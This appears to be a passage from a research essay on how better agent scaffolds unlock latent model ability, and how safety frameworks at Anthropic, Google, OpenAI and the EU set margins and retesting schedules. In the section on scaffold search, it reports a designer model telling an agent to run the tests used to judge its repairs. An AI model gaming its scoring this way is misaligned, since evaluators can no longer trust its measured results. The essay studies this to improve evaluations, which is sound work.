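Developers increasingly train a model inside the scaffold it will use, so a forecast for one can depend on the other. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% and Devstral 2 averaged 34.9%. In nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that neither model had seen in training, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and Devstral 2 scored 63.5%. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may be why it matched Devstral 2 there.

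*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters both to edit its scaffold and to solve tasks in it. On a text-classification test, its results were comparable to those of a method that uses a separate, much stronger model to design the scaffold. With such a system, a forecaster cannot test the finished model or scaffold in advance, because training produces both together.

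Scaffolds also change as models improve. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developers of Claude Code responded to better models by redesigning parts of its scaffold rather than simply removing them. They also cite Anthropic engineers who separate the model from the scaffold because a scaffold's built-in assumptions go out of date quickly.

This argument is a serious problem for forecasts that hold either the model or the scaffold fixed, such as the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified. It matters less for forecasts based on the past performance of complete agents, because those records already include the effects of developing models and scaffolds together. It does not apply to a model with public weights that nobody trains further, because researchers can search for better scaffolds and measure their effect while the model stays the same.

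### Letting a program do the inventing

If a full description of a scaffold is already the scaffold, a forecaster can try to produce the description automatically. Hu and colleagues published one of the first methods for this, Meta Agent Search:

1. The program starts an archive of known designs, such as chain of thought and debate between models, with their scores.
2. A language model, the *meta agent*, reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a Python function. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new.
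3. The program runs the new agent on a small set of validation tasks and scores it. If the code fails, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times.
4. The program adds the design and its score to the archive and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers test the designs on tasks kept out of the search.

On a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 designed agents for GPT-3.5 over 25 rounds. In round 3, it proposed an agent that writes several solutions, refines them and combines the best. It introduced different kinds of feedback in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and the best agent combined all three. The designs that introduced these ideas did not score highly at the time, so a search that kept only the top scorers might have lost them.

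On held-out questions, agents from such searches beat the best hand-made designs by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 points in maths. Agents found by searching on one set of maths problems also beat the hand-made designs on two other sets, by 25.9 and 13.2 points. The hand-made designs were simple and the model was old, so a search may not improve a mature agent as much.

Showing the meta agent an archive of earlier designs may not have helped. El and colleagues compared versions of the search on four benchmarks. The best starting design averaged 49.0% on held-out questions. The search reached 52.2% when the meta agent saw all earlier designs, 55.2% when it saw only the seven best, and 55.9% when it saw none of the designs found during the search. On two of the benchmarks, the search recovered its cost only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did.

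### More evidence for the designer

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried giving the designer more information. Their program saves the code, scores and complete run records of every scaffold it has tried. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches these files for the causes of failures and writes the next scaffold. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours.

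On a text-classification task, scaffolds scored much higher when the designer could read the full run records. The median score during the search was 34.6% when the designer saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full records. The chosen scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search had not used, compared with 70.2% for the best existing method.

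In another search, Lee and colleagues looked for a better way to find solved examples that would help a model with olympiad maths. They chose a scaffold using one model and then tried it with four others. On 200 new problems, it improved all five models' scores by 1.6 to 8.7 points, or 4.7 on average. But ordinary keyword search gave most of this improvement, and the new scaffold was only 1.3 points better than keyword search on average.

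Their result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is weaker evidence, because they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. With Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for one of the scaffolds the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks.

Choosing the highest of many scores can produce a gain this size by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points between identical runs of 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.6 points for 89 tasks. If 60 equally good scaffolds were each run once with this much random variation, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Removing this bias would take a fresh run, preferably on other tasks.

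### When the starting scaffold is already good

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, kept a separate set of test tasks and compared five models as designers. They measured the share of the remaining points that a search gained. If $s_0$ is the starting scaffold's score and $s_1$ the final one's, this is

$$g = \frac{s_1-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, is a gain of 25%. The table gives average gains from different starting scaffolds.

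| Benchmark | Starting score | Average share of remaining points gained |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.000 | 31.0% |
| GAIA | 0.475 | 16.3% |
| GAIA | 0.596 | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.000 | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.241 | 13.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.380 | 1.9% |

Searches that started from the strongest scaffolds gained an average of only about one percentage point on each benchmark. This suggests that current searches mostly find features that a competent programmer would already have included. On GAIA, searches that started from nothing averaged 0.45 with the best combination of designer and coding tool, while OpenHands scored 0.51 unmodified. Search did better on questions about office documents, where its best average was about 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the best existing scaffold.

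Searches for scaffolds are improving as models improve. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases from each of two model families, covering eight months, and found that later releases generally designed better scaffolds. A search that finds little today may therefore find more next year, even if the model that uses the scaffold stays the same.

Some of the gain was specific to the model used in the search. On three of the four benchmarks, every final scaffold kept only part of its gain when Ursekar and colleagues tried it with two other models. Their results also raise doubts about how much run records help. Designers that spent more of their actions reading results tended to gain less, and designers asked for full records in only 7 of 180 searches. But a designer may read more because its search is going badly. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they directly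 changed the designer's access to records, but they did so on only one task.

### Five scaffolds and 300 software issues

Another way to look for unused ability is to compare existing scaffolds. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software issues, all with GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues. 52 issues were solved by all five scaffolds and 184 by at least one, so the best scaffold missed 37 issues that another one solved.

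The weights didn't change, so GPT-4o must have been able to contribute to a correct repair for those 37 issues. Hao and colleagues conclude that a better scaffold could recover them. But Liu and Han's reruns showed that an unchanged agent also solves different issues each time, so the fair comparison is with five runs of a single scaffold.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this for other agents on SWE-bench Verified. The table puts their results beside those of the five scaffolds.

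| Five attempts | Average for one attempt | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, same scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, five different scaffolds | about 39% | 61.3% | 17.3% |
| Devstral 2, same scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Linear interpolation between the two unchanged agents suggests that an agent averaging 39% would solve about 57% of issues at least once in five runs and 21% every time. The five scaffolds differ from these figures by only 4 to 5 points, or about 14 issues. The best scaffold solved 49% by itself, and the same interpolation suggests that five runs of it would solve about 65%, more than all five scaffolds together. Chance could explain most of the pattern, although this comparison is rough because the models and issues differ.

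GPT-4o had unused ability in either case. If the scaffolds caused the difference, a better design might combine their strengths, but if chance caused it, several attempts with the best scaffold would do as well. Either approach would need a way to recognise the correct repair, because the benchmark's own tests picked out the successes counted in the figure of 184.

Hao and colleagues also built a search program, which gave more direct evidence on whether searching helps. Claude Opus 4.5 studied GPT-5 mini's attempts at about 20 tasks in each area and rewrote its scaffold. On held-out tasks in 13 settings, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2% with the new scaffolds and 60.6% with the best alternative method. When GPT-5 mini redesigned the scaffolds itself, the results were worse than human designs in most areas, so the success of a search depends heavily on which model does the redesigning.

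### A hopeful sentence and a fresh start

Simple changes can also bring out unused ability. In one 2026 optimisation task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems. It wrote instructions for a smaller model, received the judge's scores for some of the resulting poems, and revised the instructions. When the limit on scores was high, Opus often stopped long before reaching it.

Two changes together roughly doubled the final result. One was a prompt with general advice on searching and a statement that near-perfect scores were possible. The other was a scaffold that replaced the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted an answer, and passed the copy a summary and all the earlier results. With GPT-5.5, adding only a short note that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

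Other plausible changes worked badly. When the scaffold only told the agent to work harder, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average more than half of its allowance was left. When the agent had to use 95% of the scores before finishing, it wasted many of them on large batches of old instructions. A team with a manager and several subagents did not help either. A forecaster who knew only that the agent gave up too early would have had trouble picking the change that worked, but trying all the changes took few resources.

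The experiment may overstate how much ability goes unused in other settings. It covered only one kind of task and used five judges. The prompt also included the true and useful information that a near-perfect answer existed, and nobody could honestly tell the agent that about an unsolved problem.

### What a search can establish

Any test of a model in a scaffold gives a lower bound on what the model can do with later scaffolds, and a successful search raises that bound. The score has to come from tasks that were not used in the search, because scores seen during a search are usually too high. Ursekar and colleagues had both validation and test scores for 162 searches, and in 115 of them the final scaffold's test score was below the best validation score.

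A failed search does not put an upper bound on what scaffolding could add. The designer may have been too weak, stopped too soon, or searched a space that excluded the best design. Ursekar and colleagues allowed changes to almost any part of the scaffold's code but fixed the test environment, including its limits on network access. A search under those rules cannot show what an agent would do with a new database or laboratory instrument.

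Forecasters could test how tight the lower bound is by running a search on a newly released model and recording the best score on fresh tasks. A year later, they would compare that score with the one from the best scaffold people had built for the same model. If searches regularly came within a few points, they would be useful for forecasting the score as well as for setting a lower bound. The search would have to come first, because a model used to design scaffolds later might have been trained on descriptions of the human-built ones.

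A search also needs a score that it cannot exploit. In one saved note on software repairs, ReCreate's designer told the agent to run the tests used to judge whether a repair is correct. Doing so would amount to cheating, unless the agent had no access to those tests, in which case the note would be useless.

Many abilities, such as organising the child's party in Cotra's forecasts, can't be scored quickly. A search would have to try dozens of scaffolds, each trial might take weeks and involve real guests, and no program could grade the party.

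## How do safety tests allow for scaffolds that do not yet exist?

Developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into protected computers, before releasing it. These tests can only use the scaffolds that exist at the time, so a model that passes may become dangerous later as its developer and outsiders improve the software around it. Developers can allow for this by testing harder, testing more often, or acting before a model reaches the dangerous level.

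### Acting below the dangerous level

Davidson and colleagues recommend a *safety buffer*. The developer decides what level of ability would be dangerous, then sets a lower level at which protections begin, such as limits on who can use the model. A model that tests below the lower level will stay below the dangerous one if later scaffolds improve it by less than the difference. To set the lower level, the developer can reduce the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass before protections begin.

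Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5% across all tasks.

METR's example protocol also includes a safety margin for improvements made to the model after testing. The developer may keep improving the model until the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights. The next round will cover the developer's improvements, but thieves can keep working on their copy indefinitely.

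### A 12-point margin

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if an agent built on it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the current agent completes 38%. In logits, 38% is −0.49. One estimate from SWE-bench Verified puts the standard deviation between scaffolds at 0.92 logits. If all the tasks are equally hard, a scaffold that is better by that amount would raise the score to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-0.49+0.92)}} \approx 61\%.$$

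To keep an agent below 50% after such an improvement, the developer would have to start protections when the agent reaches 28%, or 14% to allow for an improvement twice as large. If 50% is the dangerous level, Anthropic's 10% pass mark allowed for an improvement of 2.2 logits on each task.

The result depends on how the agent's success rate varies across tasks and how much the scaffolding helps. If the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at the easiest 30% of tasks and 16% of attempts at the rest, its average is still 38%, but the same improvement would raise it only to 51%. METR's own scaffolding work on GPT-4 in 2024 added about 0.36 logits, which would take the agent in the first example to 47%, just below the threshold.

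The spread among existing scaffolds is only a rough guide to how much future ones will add, because it includes poor scaffolds and leaves out tools that nobody has built yet. Attackers will also look for the best of many future scaffolds, which could be more than one standard deviation better. The 0.92 figure comes from software repairs, so it may not apply to hacking or laboratory work.

### What the current rules require

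Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protections. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI supplemented its framework in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

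The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out what the code requires on elicitation. The last three entries in the EU row come from a sample framework that METR (2025) wrote for companies that follow the code.

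| Rules | Elicitation | Margin | Forecasts | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort", but no set method | None stated | Plans for monitoring future risk | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, and extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
| Google | Scaffolds and computation like those in systems people are likely to build | A "safety buffer" of no stated size | Alerts designed to come before a model could reach a critical level between assessments | New versions with materially greater abilities; more often if progress is fast |
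| OpenAI | The best scaffolds now available, and fine-tuning if it will release the weights | "Appropriate" margins of no stated size | Extra safeguards for models forecast to reach the highest risk level | Major new agents, significant new features, or release of the weights |
| EU code | State-of-the-art methods that match likely misusers and the expected use | "Appropriate" margins of no stated size | Estimates of when the company may reach higher risk levels | Set points during development and deployment |

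Google's rules go furthest towards covering scaffolds that do not exist yet, because they tell testers to consider what people will probably build. OpenAI tests with current scaffolds, but it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities and watches for new techniques. It also retests when it builds a much more capable agent, even for internal use. Anthropic does extra analyses only when it releases a new model or uses one internally, so it might not analyse the effects of a better scaffold for an old model until its next regular report.

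None of these rules gives the margin as a number, but Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in training scale. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a typical enhancement improves performance on the tasks it suits by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, so a single enhancement could have used up the whole buffer. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. The company says in its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer.

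When OpenAI can't calculate a margin, it can still be cautious by treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out. It has done this even without direct evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the critical threshold "with the right tools and access". The early warning was correct, but one case can't show how often such warnings will be.

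OpenAI's definition of this threshold refers to a model with tools. A new tool could therefore take an existing model over the threshold, and a test without that tool would not detect the change.

### How much elicitation is enough?

Testers can try to cause simulated harm with a model and see how far they get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive to conclude that an outsider would fail because the testers did, since the outsider may put in much more effort. Testers therefore have no clear point at which they have done enough.

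Google's framework makes an exception for AI research. Google does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating this research than it does, so it can also use its own progress as evidence. The same reasoning would not work for biological weapons, which an AI company has no reason to build.

Testers sometimes fail to use even well-known techniques. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or selection among several answers. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

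The problem is much larger in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and compared their models with the best available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

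Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates, because only 18% of the papers with full text available gave a date. For the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The larger figure may partly reflect errors in the estimated dates, or researchers who report dates may tend to use newer models.

The index compares models and does not measure how much better scaffolds would have added. Papers often omit the information needed to judge this. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Small shortfalls could also compound. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings that each preserve 90% of a system's ability together leave only 39% of it, assuming their effects are independent.

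None of the tests were repeated with better systems, so it is not known how many conclusions would change. But the conclusions in about half the abstracts are about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested. A safety evaluator who relied on such papers could mistake the failure of an old model with no tools for a limit on current agents.

### Wider margins or more frequent tests

More frequent tests reduce the margin a developer needs, but only up to a point. Let $e$ be the ability that testers miss with today's scaffolds, $r$ the yearly improvement from better scaffolds, and $T$ the number of years before the developer can test again and act on the result. With $e$ and $r$ in logits, the margin $m$ must be at least

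$$m = e + rT.$$

Suppose that $e$ is 0.3, $r$ is 0.6 and the dangerous level is a score of 50%. A developer that retests every six months should start protections at a score of 35%. Retesting every three months raises this threshold only to 39%, because each test still misses the same amount of ability. If rushed tests miss another 0.15 logits, the threshold falls back to 35%.

Anthropic originally required tests every three months, but found that its teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

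The formula also assumes steady improvement. If someone invents a much better scaffold the day after a test, the developer may not discover the danger for months. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how people use a model through its online service and block risky enhancements as they appear. If the monitoring works, it could shorten $T$ to days and reduce the need for a wide margin.

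A wide margin will lead developers to restrict some models that would never have become dangerous. Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long agent runs and work unrelated to cybersecurity. If developers put similar safeguards on every model that scored above 14% in the earlier example, they would disrupt many people's work for little benefit.

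Repeated false alarms may also tempt a company to raise its alert threshold. Under its framework, Google can update a threshold after a model reaches it if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Such a change is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it could also remove the safety margin just when the company needs it.

Developers can limit the harm from false alarms by starting with a mild response. When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, Google first analyses the risk and then decides what protections to apply. When Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports do not restrict users, so writing some that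 turn out to be unnecessary does little harm.

### When the developer cannot take the model back

Retesting is much less useful once a developer has released a model's weights. It may show that a new scaffold has made the model dangerous, but the developer can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the AI Act, including by recalling models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recall could stop a company from offering a model but would not erase copies people had already downloaded.

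For released weights, $T$ is therefore the whole period in which someone might want to misuse the model. If that is three years, the margin in the example grows to 2.1 logits, and the developer should not release the weights of a model that scores above 11%. Outsiders can also fine-tune the weights, which could increase the model's abilities further. OpenAI's rules allow for this by including fine-tuning in the tests before release.

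A developer could also offer the model through an online service first, and release the weights only after outsiders have spent a year building scaffolds for it. If one of these scaffolds proved dangerous, the developer could still restrict access. During that year, the developer would see some of the improvements that the margin would otherwise have to cover, but not what people could achieve by fine-tuning the weights.
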